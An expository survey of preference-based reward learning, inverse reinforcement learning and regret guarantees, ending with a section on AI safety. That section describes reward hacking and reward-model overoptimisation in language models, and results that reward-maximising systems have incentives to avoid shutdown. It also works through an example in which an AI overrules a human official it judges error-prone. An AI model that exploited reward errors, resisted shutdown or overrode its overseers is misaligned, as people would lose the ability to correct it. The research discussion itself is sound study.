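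true value of chosen policy ≥ its penalised estimate ≥ penalised estimate of best policy ≥ true value of best policy − 2 × (best policy's penalty).

Only the data's coverage of the best policy matters here. In the example, the bound on regret is 0.52, compared with 20 for the rule that picks the highest score.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved a similar result for rewards learned from people's comparisons. They assumed the true reward is linear in known features and that people answer as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward then converges to the true reward, but a policy that maximises this estimate can still be poor if the data covers some options badly. A policy that maximises a pessimistic estimate does well if the data covers good options.

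Pessimism also has drawbacks. The designer must know γ and how likely each response was to appear in the data, and Lee and colleagues warn that a worst-case value for γ can be far too crude. The rule also misses good options that are rare. If the third answer had really been worth 10, the rule would still have picked the brief answer and lost 5. RLHF's KL penalty works in a similar way, but it lacks this guarantee unless the designer sets its strength based on the size of the errors.

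### Fitting scores or differences

A reward model can also lead to a bad choice when every option is common in the data. Lee and colleagues construct a case in which the options appear in different circumstances. In a version of their example, people rate plain and formal answers on two topics.

| | Cooking | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 7 | 1 |
| Formal answer | 6 | 0 |

The plain answer is better by 1 on both topics. But suppose the topics are equally common, and 75% of the cooking answers in the data are formal while 75% of the tax answers are plain. The average rating is then 2.5 for plain answers and 4.5 for formal ones. A reward model that cannot represent the effect of the topic will favour formal answers on both topics, however much data it has.

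Fitting the difference between two answers on the same topic avoids this error, because the effect of the topic cancels out. This is a good reason to ask people to compare responses to the same prompt, even when they could rate each response separately.

However, separate scores contain more information than differences if the data rarely pairs options whose values differ. In Lee and colleagues' simulations without any topic-like effect, fitting scores gave lower regret than fitting differences in every problem where all the options could appear in the data.

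They also tested both methods on responses from a small Llama model, using 800 prompts for training and 200 for evaluation. Three existing reward models supplied the "true" scores in separate runs. Fitting differences gave lower regret in all three runs once there were at least 64 scored responses per prompt. With 512, it reduced regret by 9.7% to 24.0%. Nobody has that many human ratings per prompt, so the experiment mainly shows that the better method depends on the amount of data.

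### Reward functions that fit the same data

Some errors remain even with unlimited data, because several reward functions can fit it equally well. This is *partial identifiability*. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward function each kind of data fails to detect. The main changes are these:

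- *Rescaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- *Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where γ is now the discount factor.
- *Redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. If a delivery van skids on half its turns at a corner, it makes no difference on average whether every turn has a reward of −1 or a clean turn has 0 and a skid −2.
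- *Masking* changes the rewards for steps that can never happen.

Potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged because the terms it adds to the reward cancel along a route. Without discounting, they sum to Φ at the end of the route minus Φ at the start, whichever way the van goes. Suppose each move has a reward of −1 and Φ is minus the distance to the destination. A move towards the destination has a shaped reward of −1 + 1 = 0, and a move away has −1 − 1 = −2. These are the optimal advantages from the van example. When the outcome of each move is certain, the optimal advantage is the true reward after potential shaping, which is another reason why optimising the advantage works.

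The table shows how much an unlimited amount of each kind of data can determine. A segment can be any stretch of behaviour, while a complete run begins at a starting state and continues to the end.

| Data | Changes it cannot detect | Always enough to find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of segments of any length | Masking of impossible steps | Yes |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with the same Φ in all starting states; masking of unreachable steps | Yes |
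| Choices between gambles over complete runs | The same, plus rescaling | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of segments | Masking and rescaling; in some environments, other changes that preserve the order of the rewards and keep zero at zero | No |
| Demonstrations in which worse actions are exponentially less likely | Potential shaping, redistribution and masking of unreachable steps | Yes |
| Demonstrations of optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states visited, without making it worthwhile to leave them | Yes |

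Comparisons of segments determine so much about the reward because they can include an empty segment, which has a return of zero. If someone prefers a step to the empty segment 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives that step a reward of 1. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on people making mistakes exactly as the model predicts.

Ambiguity about the reward is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to an acceptable decision. By this standard, most kinds of data are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment they came from. The main exception is error-free comparisons, because they give only the order of the outcomes, which may not determine whether a gamble is worth taking.

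An optimal policy can remain optimal even after very large changes to the reward. For a one-off decision, we can change the scores in any way that keeps the best option scoring highest. In a sequential task, we can assign any new value to each state, as long as optimal actions achieve exactly that value and all other actions achieve less, by any amount.

That freedom can cause problems if the optimiser isn't perfect. Suppose the learned scores for policies B, A and C are 10, 9 and 0, while the official values them at 7, 5.2 and 6.8. Both sets of scores make B the best policy. But an optimiser that misses B and picks the second-best policy will choose A and lose 1.8, whereas with the true utilities it would choose C and lose 0.2. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that, in practice, it may be wise to preserve the order of all the policies. Ambiguity that is harmless in one environment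 can also cause a serious error in another.

### Watching someone who makes few mistakes

An agent that acts well reveals little about its reward function. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers an observer who knows only that an agent's average regret tends to zero. In general, this observer can infer only which action the agent prefers in each state. Suppose the agent always takes the same action. Its regret is zero if that action has reward 1 and the others have reward 0, but also if all the actions have equal rewards. The observer cannot distinguish these cases, so no method can guarantee that the error in the predicted reward will shrink.

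Knowing the preferred actions is enough for imitation. If the observer copies the agent's most recent action in each state, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret is at most the agent's regret bound plus the number of states. The observer's average regret therefore tends to zero as well, even if its estimate of the reward never improves.

The same paper shows that an observer can recover the whole reward function from an agent that keeps making mistakes, if the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β × estimated reward) and its estimates approach the truth over time. The logarithms of the action frequencies then reveal the differences in reward, as error rates do in the Bradley–Terry model. If the agent keeps trying every action and its total estimation error grows like √T, the observer's average error shrinks roughly like 1/√T.

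### Learning a policy without a reward function

If a good decision requires knowing only the best action in each state, learning a reward function may be unnecessary. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024) avoid it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* with an algorithm called Batched Sequential Action Dueling (BSAD). They argue that reward models easily overfit their data and misjudge behaviour unlike anything in it.

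BSAD starts at the last step of a task and works backwards:

1. Explore the earlier steps so as to reach every state at the current step often enough.
2. In each state, choose an action that could still be the best and a strong rival. Try each one M times, followed by the best actions already found for later steps.
3. Ask a person which batch of M runs had the higher average return, and update the two actions' win rates.
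4. Once one action in every state has clearly beaten all its rivals, fix those actions and move one step earlier.

Comparing batches solves a problem with comparing single runs, where the option with the higher average return can lose most of the time. The earlier gamble, which returns 10 with probability 0.4 and −1 otherwise, has a higher average return than the certain return of 1, but it wins only 40% of error-free comparisons between single runs. With batches of ten runs, it wins 95% of comparisons.

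The number of runs that BSAD needs is of order

S × A³ × H³ × M × log(1/δ) / (m × p)²,

up to further logarithmic factors. There are S states, A actions and H steps, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The margin m is the smallest amount by which an optimal action's win rate exceeds one half. For the state that is hardest to reach, p is the probability of reaching it under the policy that does so most often. Halving m or p therefore quadruples the number of runs.

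Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning from comparisons is almost no harder than learning from observed rewards, apart from extra factors that depend on the numbers of actions and steps. In a simulated task with two steps, BSAD learned about as well as a standard algorithm that saw the true rewards. It took 171 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 and 5.9 seconds for two methods that infer a reward. But BSAD settled on the wrong policy when the batches contained only two or four runs.

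The conclusion depends heavily on the person who answers, because BSAD assumes that she always identifies the better batch. The batch size that guarantees a correct result is of order D²/Δ², where D is the largest possible return and Δ is the smallest gap in value between the best action and another. If D is 10 and Δ is 0.1, she may have to compare two batches of about 10,000 runs each without error. Zhang and colleagues reply that people already judge policies by looking at several examples, which is reasonable for small batches. The bound is also proportional to the number of states, so it is far too large to be useful in text generation, where every partial response is a state.

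Skipping the reward function doesn't remove the need for coverage. BSAD gets good coverage because it decides which states to visit. When the data is fixed, poor coverage limits every method, as Lee and colleagues prove with a deliberately difficult case:

1. In each of many situations, there are two options. One of them makes up only a fraction 1/C of the data.
2. The rare option is either slightly better or slightly worse than the common one, depending on a hidden sign.
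3. Each wrong guess about a sign adds a fixed amount to the regret. Keeping regret low therefore means recovering the signs, and nothing else about the reward matters.
4. Each rare option appears so seldom that the data hardly differs between a positive and a negative sign, so any method will often guess wrong.

With N noisy scores and F candidate reward functions, the expected regret is at least on the order of the largest possible reward times √(C × log F / N). This bound applies to every learner, including one that learns a policy directly from the data. If the rare options become ten times rarer, the system needs ten times as much data for the same guarantee. When no candidate reward function is exactly right, the bound has an extra term that more data does not reduce.

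A system that can choose its questions has a better way to reduce the data it needs, and it can still keep a reward model. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner and colleagues (2021) maintain a probability distribution over reward functions and use it to find policies that could plausibly be optimal. They then choose the question that is most informative about the difference in return between two such policies. They report similar or better policies than earlier methods with significantly fewer questions. Regan and Boutilier used the same principle with worst-case regret instead of probabilities.

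### Three kinds of guarantee

Theoretical results can bound cumulative regret, the regret of the final policy, or the error in the learned reward. Papers often describe all three kinds of result as showing that a method learns efficiently, though the guarantees are very different.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns from M imperfect sources, such as annotators and automated judges. In each of K episodes, every source compares the system's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. The sources can be biased, but each one's preference probabilities differ from an ideal judge's by at most ω in total. Cumulative regret is then of order √(K/M) + ω, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do substantially better.

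Suppose K is 10,000, M is 4 and ω is 50. Ignoring constants, the bound is 50 + 50 = 100. Using more sources reduces only the first term, because averaging doesn't remove a bias that the sources share. Treating all the answers as unbiased can raise the regret to order ω√K, which is 5,000 here.

The table compares this result with four others.

| What the guarantee limits | Result | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
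|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative regret | Gupta and colleagues | Linear utility; the person's best choice is visible after every round | Order √d in total |
| Cumulative regret | Shi and colleagues | One true objective; a known link between reward and preference probability; limited total bias | Order √(K/M) + ω in total |
| Regret of the final policy | Lee and colleagues, with pessimism | Fixed data that covers the best policy; a known limit on average error | At most 2γ√(C − 1) |
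| Regret of the final policy | Zhang and colleagues | Error-free comparisons of large batches; freedom to explore | Zero, with probability close to 1, after enough runs |
| Reward error | Ge and colleagues | Linear utility; error-free answers; freedom to choose the questions | At most ε, after order d log(√d/ε) answers |

If the learned reward is within ε of the true reward for every option, the policy that maximises it has regret of at most 2ε. A limit on cumulative regret also limits the final policy's expected regret if the task is the same each round, because the system can pick one of its past policies at random as the final one. The expected regret of that policy equals the average regret per round, which would be about 100/10,000, or 0.01, with Shi and colleagues' figures.

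The reverse doesn't hold. A system can find the best policy while knowing little about the reward, as BSAD does, and it can waste many runs on bad actions before finding it. A guarantee on the final policy is therefore enough for an agency that makes one choice from a known list, but not for an agency that experiments on real applicants.

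## What happens when the options change or the feedback stops

Most guarantees of low regret apply to a particular list of options. In the housing example, two answers showed that w is between 0.625 and 1, so A was certain to be the best of the three policies. Suppose a new policy D then becomes available, which scores 11 for efficiency (beyond the original ten-point scale) and 0 for equity. Its utility is 11w.

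D's utility minus A's is 11w − (2 + 8w) = 3w − 2. If w is 1, D is better by 1, and if w is 0.625, A is better by 0.125. A's maximum regret has therefore risen from 0 to 1, and the agency can no longer be sure A is best.

An agency that had estimated w to within 0.01 could choose wrongly between A and D only if their utilities differed by at most 0.03, because an error of 0.01 in w shifts the estimated gap between them by 0.03.

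### From error in the weights to regret

The same reasoning works for any linear utility function and any list of options. Let u be the true weights and û the estimate. Let x be the option that scores highest under û, and y the one that scores highest under u. As in the analysis of proper learners, the regret is at most (u − û) · (y − x), which is at most |u − û| × |y − x| by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

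If the diameter of an option set is the largest distance between two of its options, then

regret ≤ error in the weights × diameter of the option set.

In the example, an error of 0.01 in w makes the weight on equity wrong by 0.01 too, so the combined error has length 0.014. A and D are 2.24 apart, which gives a limit of 0.032, close to the exact figure of 0.03. If B and C are also available, C and D are the furthest apart, at 13.5, so the limit rises to 0.19.

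Zilberstein and colleagues use the same inequality to show that accurate weights give accurate utilities for every outcome profile of length 1. Because the scores are never negative, no two of their profiles are more than √2 apart. An error of ε in the weights therefore lowers utility by at most 1.41ε, compared with the general limit of 2ε.

The bound covers options that nobody had thought of when the official answered the questions, but options ten times as far apart can cause ten times the regret. For the bound to hold, the new options must differ only in attributes whose weights the agency has estimated, so an accurate w doesn't help the agency choose between two policies that differ in how soon people move in.

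### Why a regret bound may not carry over

This is why Zilberstein and colleagues prefer an estimate they can reuse when the achievable policies change. A regret bound limits how far the chosen policy can fall short of the others on the current list. It doesn't cover policies added later, and it can be small even when the weights are still very uncertain. A's maximum regret was zero even though more than a third of w's range was still possible.

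The argument applies only to adding options, because removing them cannot raise the maximum regret of a policy that stays on the list. When the list grows, the official's earlier answers and the pairwise maximum regrets between the old policies remain valid, so the agency only has to compare D with A, B and C. Without asking the official another question, it can find that D has a maximum regret of 0.125 and switch to it. It can then settle the choice by asking one more question, "A or D?"

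Estimating w to within 0.01 takes six halving questions in total, compared with two for the original decision. If each new policy required one more question, minimising regret would also have taken six questions after four changes. The case for recovering w is strongest when the options change often, or when the official won't be available to answer more questions.

The two approaches also converge as the list becomes more varied. Suppose it contains every outcome profile of length 1. The best profile for someone whose weights u also have length 1 is u itself, with a utility of 1. Choosing û instead gives a utility of û · u, so the regret is

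1 − û · u = ½|û − u|².

Zilberstein and colleagues use this equation to turn minimax regret into a way to recover utility. If the maximum regret on this list is 0.00125, the weights are accurate to within 0.05, and this guarantee carries over to other lists.

They also criticise the minimax regret method they tested because it gives a bound on the loss after the questions are asked, but no limit in advance on how many questions it will take to reach a target. Their own cutting-plane phase has the same weakness.

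A regret method can use a limit on the number of questions from utility recovery. The agency can ask the halving questions of Ge and colleagues until all the possible weights are within ε of some central estimate. By the bound above, the best option under that estimate then has a maximum regret of at most ε times the diameter. The agency can also compute maximum regret after every answer and stop once it is small enough, which may take far fewer questions than the limit.

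### Changing options with and without feedback

The online learners of Sakaue and of Gupta and colleagues keep total regret bounded even when the options change every round, as long as the person keeps revealing good choices.

Suppose the agency chooses between A and D every month and knows only that w is between 0.625 and 1. The table shows the most it could lose.

| What the agency does | First month | Total after 12 months |
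|---|---|---|
| Keeps A, with no feedback | 1 | 12 |
| Switches to D, with no feedback | 0.125 | 1.5 |
| Uses an estimate of w within 0.01, with no feedback | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Starts with D and sees the official's own choice each month | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Over the year, an agency with a rough idea of w and regular feedback has a better guarantee than one with an accurate estimate and no feedback. Without feedback, a small error in the estimate can cause the same mistake indefinitely, even though one correction from the official would end it.

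The same is true of the general bounds. With the usual scaling, two options can be up to 2 apart, so an error of 0.01 in the weights allows a loss of 0.02 per round. After about 920 rounds, the total could exceed 18.4, Gupta and colleagues' limit for two attributes over any number of rounds. But the online guarantee would require someone to make all 920 choices, while recovering two weights takes only a few questions.

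If feedback stops, an online learner's past success is evidence of future success only if the new options resemble the old ones. If each list comes independently from the same distribution, the agency can pick one of a proper learner's past estimates at random and use it on new lists. With 17 attributes and 10,000 rounds, Gupta and colleagues' bound limits the expected regret on a new list to about 0.005. The guarantee no longer holds if the lists start to differ in an attribute that never mattered before.

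### When the environment changes

For policies that act over time, the options can also change because the *dynamics* change. The dynamics are the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. For example, roadworks change where a delivery van can go but not what its driver wants. Expected return is still linear in the rewards, so the weight-error bound still applies. The problem is learning the rewards accurately enough.

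*Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates a reward function from demonstrations. A machine that learned a driver's goals this way could use them in a new city, where copying the driver's turns would be useless. But Skalse and colleagues showed that demonstrations leave the reward function partly undetermined, and that differences between the possible reward functions that were harmless in the old environment can matter in a new one.

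When a learner has watched the van on open roads, the demonstrations fit two reward functions equally well. The first gives −1 for every move, and the second gives 0 for moves towards the destination and −2 for moves away. Roadworks then block the road three cells from the destination, and the detour takes five moves, the first of which leads away from the destination. Under the first reward function, the van takes the detour. Under the second, the detour has a return of −2, but driving into the barrier still counts as a move towards the destination and has a reward of 0, so the best policy is to drive into the barrier forever.

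The second reward function is the optimal advantage on the open roads. A system that learns advantages from people's judgements of regret would have the same problem, because people base those judgements on the old roads.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that none of the standard models of how demonstrators behave can guarantee that a learned reward has the right optimal policies under arbitrary new dynamics or a new discount factor. A new starting point causes no difficulty in the paper's setting, where the learner knows what the demonstrator would do in every state.

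The paper compares two reward functions for a risky action with two possible outcomes. The first function gives the outcomes rewards of 1 and 0.5, and the second gives them 0.5 and 1. If the outcomes are equally likely, the action is worth 0.75 on average under both functions. If the alternative is a safe action worth 0.7, the risky action is better under both, so no demonstration can distinguish them. But if the first outcome becomes certain, the risky action is worth 1 under the first function and 0.5 under the second, so the safe action is now better under the second function only.

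### Conditions for transfer

One way to make rewards transferable is to assume that they depend only on the state. If every cell except the destination has a fixed reward, the learner can't assign different rewards to moves towards and away from the destination. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies when this assumption yields *disentangled* rewards, which have the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. The assumption is a poor one when people care how they reach a state, such as when one route has a toll.

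Another way is to watch people with the same goals in different environments. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) call a reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, under any dynamics in the set, the policy that maximises it loses at most ε under the true reward. They assume that experts take every action with some probability and better actions with higher probability.

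Earlier work had shown that two environments are enough if the learner knows each expert's exact policy and the only change to the reward that would leave both policies the same is adding a constant to every reward. Adding a constant doesn't affect which policy is best. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that meeting this condition on the reward isn't enough when the learner has only a finite number of demonstrations.

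Their counterexample has a good state and a bad state. Actions have no effect in the first environment and almost none in the second, so the experts act nearly at random in both. A reward function that gives the bad state a higher reward fits this behaviour almost perfectly. In a third environment, where the agent can stay in the good state, a policy that maximised the learned reward would leave that state at every opportunity.

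The two environments must therefore differ by enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference by an angle θ between the sets of reward changes that each environment fails to detect. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, that reward is ε-transferable to all dynamics, with

ε = ε̂ / (c × sin²(θ/2)),

where c depends on the problem. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large. With only one expert, they guarantee approximate transfer to environments that are similar enough to the original.

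The guarantees are weak in practice because c can be tiny. For the usual model of random behaviour, with four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, one factor in the bound is 4¹², or about 17 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that these are worst-case conditions and might be improved. In their tests on a small grid, transfer improved as stronger winds made the two training environments more different. These tests used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each expert.

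### Choosing where to watch

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses the environment for each demonstration. It first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one that would add the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

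After the first phase, the loss in any available environment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. A new environment adds a further error if its best policy depends on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. More demonstrations in the available environments cannot reduce this error.

The most informative environments can be ones where the expert fails. In tests with 100 random mazes, the learner often chose mazes with no route to any goal. The expert's random wandering in these mazes showed that no reachable square was better than another. A learner that chose its mazes from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through the mazes did with 100.

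Villin and colleagues also tested several methods on 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. The table shows each method's largest loss, multiplied by 100, both when the training environments differed from each other to a similar degree and when some were much more distinctive than others.

| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a reward, choosing environments actively from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
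| Learn a reward, cycling through the environments | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learn a reward in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copy the expert's actions in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Imitate experts across varied environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

A reward learned in one environment transferred less well than copying the expert's actions from that environment, so recovering a reward does not guarantee better transfer. With varied demonstrations, the reward learners did best, although imitation came close when the environments differed to a similar degree. The experiments used only 20 states and simulated experts whose level of randomness was given to the learner.

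Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most methods assume people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, but behavioural research suggests otherwise. Villin and colleagues' guarantees allow for imperfect experts, but with an extra error proportional to how far those experts fall short.

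A designer who knows the new environment in advance doesn't need a reward that transfers everywhere. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) solve the equations for the old and new environments together instead of estimating the reward first and optimising it afterwards. This removes the main effect of one source of error in estimating the reward, and they prove regret guarantees for the resulting policy. According to Villin and colleagues, the method needs demonstrations that cover the situations the new policy will meet.

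Bradley–Terry comparisons of segments can reveal more about the reward than demonstrations can, but only for steps that are possible in the environment. A car can't drive into a barrier on open roads, so the comparisons would leave the reward for doing so undetermined. A designer could address this by showing people hypothetical clips of a blocked road.

### Which decisions suit each approach

Minimax regret suits an agency that must choose once from a known list, such as possible sites for a shelter. It needs few questions and shows the largest possible loss. It also works for a list that changes occasionally, if someone can answer a question or two each time.

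Online learning suits frequent decisions that a person reviews anyway, such as treatment proposals that a doctor accepts or replaces. The options can change every time, but occasional mistakes must be tolerable.

Recovering utility is better when a system must choose among unfamiliar options without further feedback, or when an optimiser will search for policies that nobody has listed. The designer should estimate how wrong the weights could be and check that the questions covered every attribute that might matter. If the environment may change, the designer also needs demonstrations from several different environments, or comparisons that include outcomes the current environment doesn't allow.

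An agency could also combine the approaches by using the first two questions to choose between A, B and C, then asking a few more to narrow down w before the official leaves office.

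## Which approach is safer for AI systems

The safety of each approach for AI systems depends mostly on what happens when its assumptions fail, because a system that acts quickly or irreversibly may do a lot of harm before anyone notices a mistake. A housing agency that chooses a slightly worse policy, by contrast, can review the choice next year.

### Optimising an imperfect reward

The main safety argument against utility recovery is that a strong optimiser will find and exploit errors in the estimate, which researchers call *reward hacking*. A reward function can match people's wishes about ordinary behaviour and still give its highest score to something they would hate. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* gives the example of a fleet of self-driving cars that earns reward for the average speed of traffic. The cars learn to block the on-ramp so that other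 vehicles can't join the motorway.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then optimised responses against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. The gain in true quality roughly followed

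d(α − βd) when they sampled many responses and kept the best, and

d(α − β log d) when they used reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, the first formula gives a gain of 1 at d = 2 and no gain at all at d = 4, although the learned score keeps rising. Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping the training earlier.

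Moderate optimisation improved true quality in these results, so recovering utility can still be useful. But a designer needs some way other than the learned score to tell when to stop optimising.

### Repairing a reward

A supporter of recovery can reply that an explicit reward function is something people can correct. In the reward-repair method, a designer writes a first version, and comparisons are used only to learn a correction g:

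repaired reward = original reward + g.

The method repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Ask people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as an imitation of human drivers.
3. Refit g to all the comparisons so far.

Two penalties limit the changes to the original reward. One keeps the correction g close to zero wherever the original reward ranked a pair correctly. The other applies to pairs it ranked wrongly, and keeps g close to zero on the behaviour people preferred. Suppose blocking the on-ramp originally scores 10 and normal driving scores 7. Either raising the 7 or lowering the 10 could correct the order, and the second penalty favours lowering the 10. This suits the most common kind of reward hacking, in which the designer's reward scores some bad behaviour too highly. Both penalties fade over time in case the reward has a different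 kind of error.

The researchers prove a regret bound for a version that can also compare other pairs of policies. This version considers only policies that could still be optimal and picks the pair whose difference is most uncertain. Total regret over T rounds is of order d√T, ignoring other factors, if the return is linear in d known features, people follow the Bradley–Terry model and the designer knows the environment's dynamics. One of the ignored factors becomes very large when returns can differ widely, as in Wang and colleagues' bound.

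The main experiments use a version that compares only the current policy with the reference, because finding all the possibly optimal policies is intractable in complex tasks. The bound doesn't cover this version, but the researchers prove that its policy is at least as good as the reference once retraining stops changing it. The proof assumes that people report regret and never make mistakes, whereas the simulated people in the experiments compared returns and made errors according to the Bradley–Terry model.

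The experiments covered four tasks: traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and watering tomatoes in a small grid world. Within the number of comparisons available, reward repair matched or beat every competing method on all four tasks, including methods that learned a reward from scratch. After two updates, it was well ahead on every task except traffic control. Each result is an average of only three runs.

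The repaired rewards were also good enough to train new policies from different random starting points. With the insulin reward, however, training for longer than the repair process did eventually lowered true performance. Repair can therefore remove the errors that the current optimiser exploits but leave others that a stronger optimiser could exploit.

### Reward models and direct preference optimisation

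Direct preference optimisation (DPO) may seem safer if a learned reward is dangerous to optimise, because it needs no separate reward model. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) gives the usual practical reasons for choosing DPO: reward models can be resource-intensive or unstable to learn and optimise.

DPO still implies a reward. Under a KL penalty of strength γ, the policy φ that maximises a reward r gives each response y to a prompt x a probability proportional to φ₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/γ), where φ₀ is the initial model. Rearranging this gives

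r(x, y) = γ log[φ(y | x)/φ₀(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt.

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, where the constant cancels out.

The implied reward can be wrong in the same ways as an explicit one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) repeated the earlier measurements for DPO and two related methods. Quality again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the initial model. The decline often began before training had gone through the data once.

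Training with DPO can make the preferred response less likely even as DPO's own measure improves. Suppose the initial model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.3, the rejected one 0.3, and all other responses 0.4 in total. Training might change these to 0.2, 0.02 and 0.78. The preferred response is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, so with γ = 1 the predicted chance that the person prefers it rises from 50% to 91%. By DPO's measure this is a large improvement, even though most of the probability is now on responses that nobody compared.

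An explicit reward model has an advantage here because it can score those other responses while the policy trains. Developers can also compare its scores with fresh human judgements and look for a growing gap. DPO's implied reward is a weaker check because it comes from the policy itself, so if training makes an invented answer much more likely, the implied reward for that answer rises too.

Evidence also favours separate reward models when the aim is to judge responses. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that implied rewards depend more on superficial features of the wording, and often generalise worse as a result. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that direct methods have limits when people disagree, which is a further reason to prefer a reward model. These findings do not make a separate reward model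 safe to optimise without limit, and a neural network's scores are much harder to inspect than six weights on transplant outcomes.

### Why an uncertain system might defer

The strongest safety argument for recovering utility applies to systems that allow for error in their estimate of it. A system that maximises a fixed reward usually has an incentive to avoid being switched off, because it can't earn reward afterwards. Turner (2022) proves in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that, in a range of environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that keep the system running.

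An *assistance game* changes the system's objective. The system tries to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) analysed a simple case in *The Off-Switch Game*. The system has thought of an action whose utility to the person is U, and it can act, switch itself off, or let the person decide. If switching off is worth 0 and the person knows U, then the expected values are:

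act: E[U]

switch off: 0

defer: E[max(U, 0)]

Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, deferring is always at least as good as the alternatives. It is strictly better if U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose housing policy B is in force and a system considers replacing it with A. The official has already said that she prefers A to C, so w is between 0.5 and 1, and the system treats every value in that range as equally likely. The change is worth 8w − 5, which ranges from −1 to 3 and averages 1. If the official decides, she blocks the change when w is below 0.625, which raises the expected value to 1.125, so asking her is worth 0.125. The system has no reason to ask if asking would lose more than 0.125 in value, or if it already knows that w is above 0.625.

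The argument also depends on the official choosing well. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the size of the gain or loss, deferring is worth

(1 − e) × 1.125 − e × 0.125 = 1.125 − 1.25e.

When e is above 10%, this is less than 1, so the system should act without asking. But the decision depends on the error rate the system assumes. If the official never makes mistakes but the system assumes she is wrong 20% of the time, it will overrule her, and there is a 25% chance that this makes her worse off.

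A wrong set of possible utility functions causes a similar problem. If the official also cares about how soon people move in, but the system models only efficiency and equity, her answers may make it confident of a w that doesn't describe her preferences. It will then stop deferring to her because it wrongly treats her preferences as known.

Minimax regret also gives a system a reason to ask another question. In the example, A's maximum regret is 1, so a system with a regret threshold of 0.5 would ask one without needing probabilities for w. But the system would still have the second problem, because its guarantee covers only the utility functions in its set.

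### Helping someone who is still learning

The off-switch argument assumes that the person already knows what is good for her. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies someone who is still finding out. In each round she suggests an option, a robot decides which option to use, and only she sees the reward.

If the human already knows the best option and makes only occasional mistakes, the robot can use whichever option she has suggested most often. Its expected total regret then stays finite however long the task lasts. The same rule can fail badly if the human is still learning which option is best. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. A human who always suggests the option with the best average so far might try the second option once, get 0, and go back to the first. If the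 robot copies her, neither of them tries the second option again, and they lose an average of 0.2 per round forever.

The robot can fix this by trying every option occasionally, but less and less often, and otherwise following her most common suggestion. Average regret then tends to zero, as long as she suggests the option with the best record more often than any other. But the robot has to override some of her suggestions to do this, so a robot that always defers would be less helpful.

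Chan and colleagues also trained robots to assist five kinds of simulated learner in tasks with four options and 50 rounds. The table shows how much each robot changed the total reward, which could be at most 50.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot has the correct model | Robot assumes she already knows the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
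| Repeats an option after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it is likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Options that could plausibly be very good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Nearly optimal learning | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the wrong model, the robot made four of the five learners worse off than they would have been alone. But a roughly correct model was often good enough. A robot trained on the first kind of learner also helped the next three.

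The learner who repeats successes and switches after failures benefits most because the robot can tell from her next suggestion whether the last option paid off. With this robot's help, her average regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. Across the learners tested, those whose choices revealed more about the best option had lower regret with assistance.

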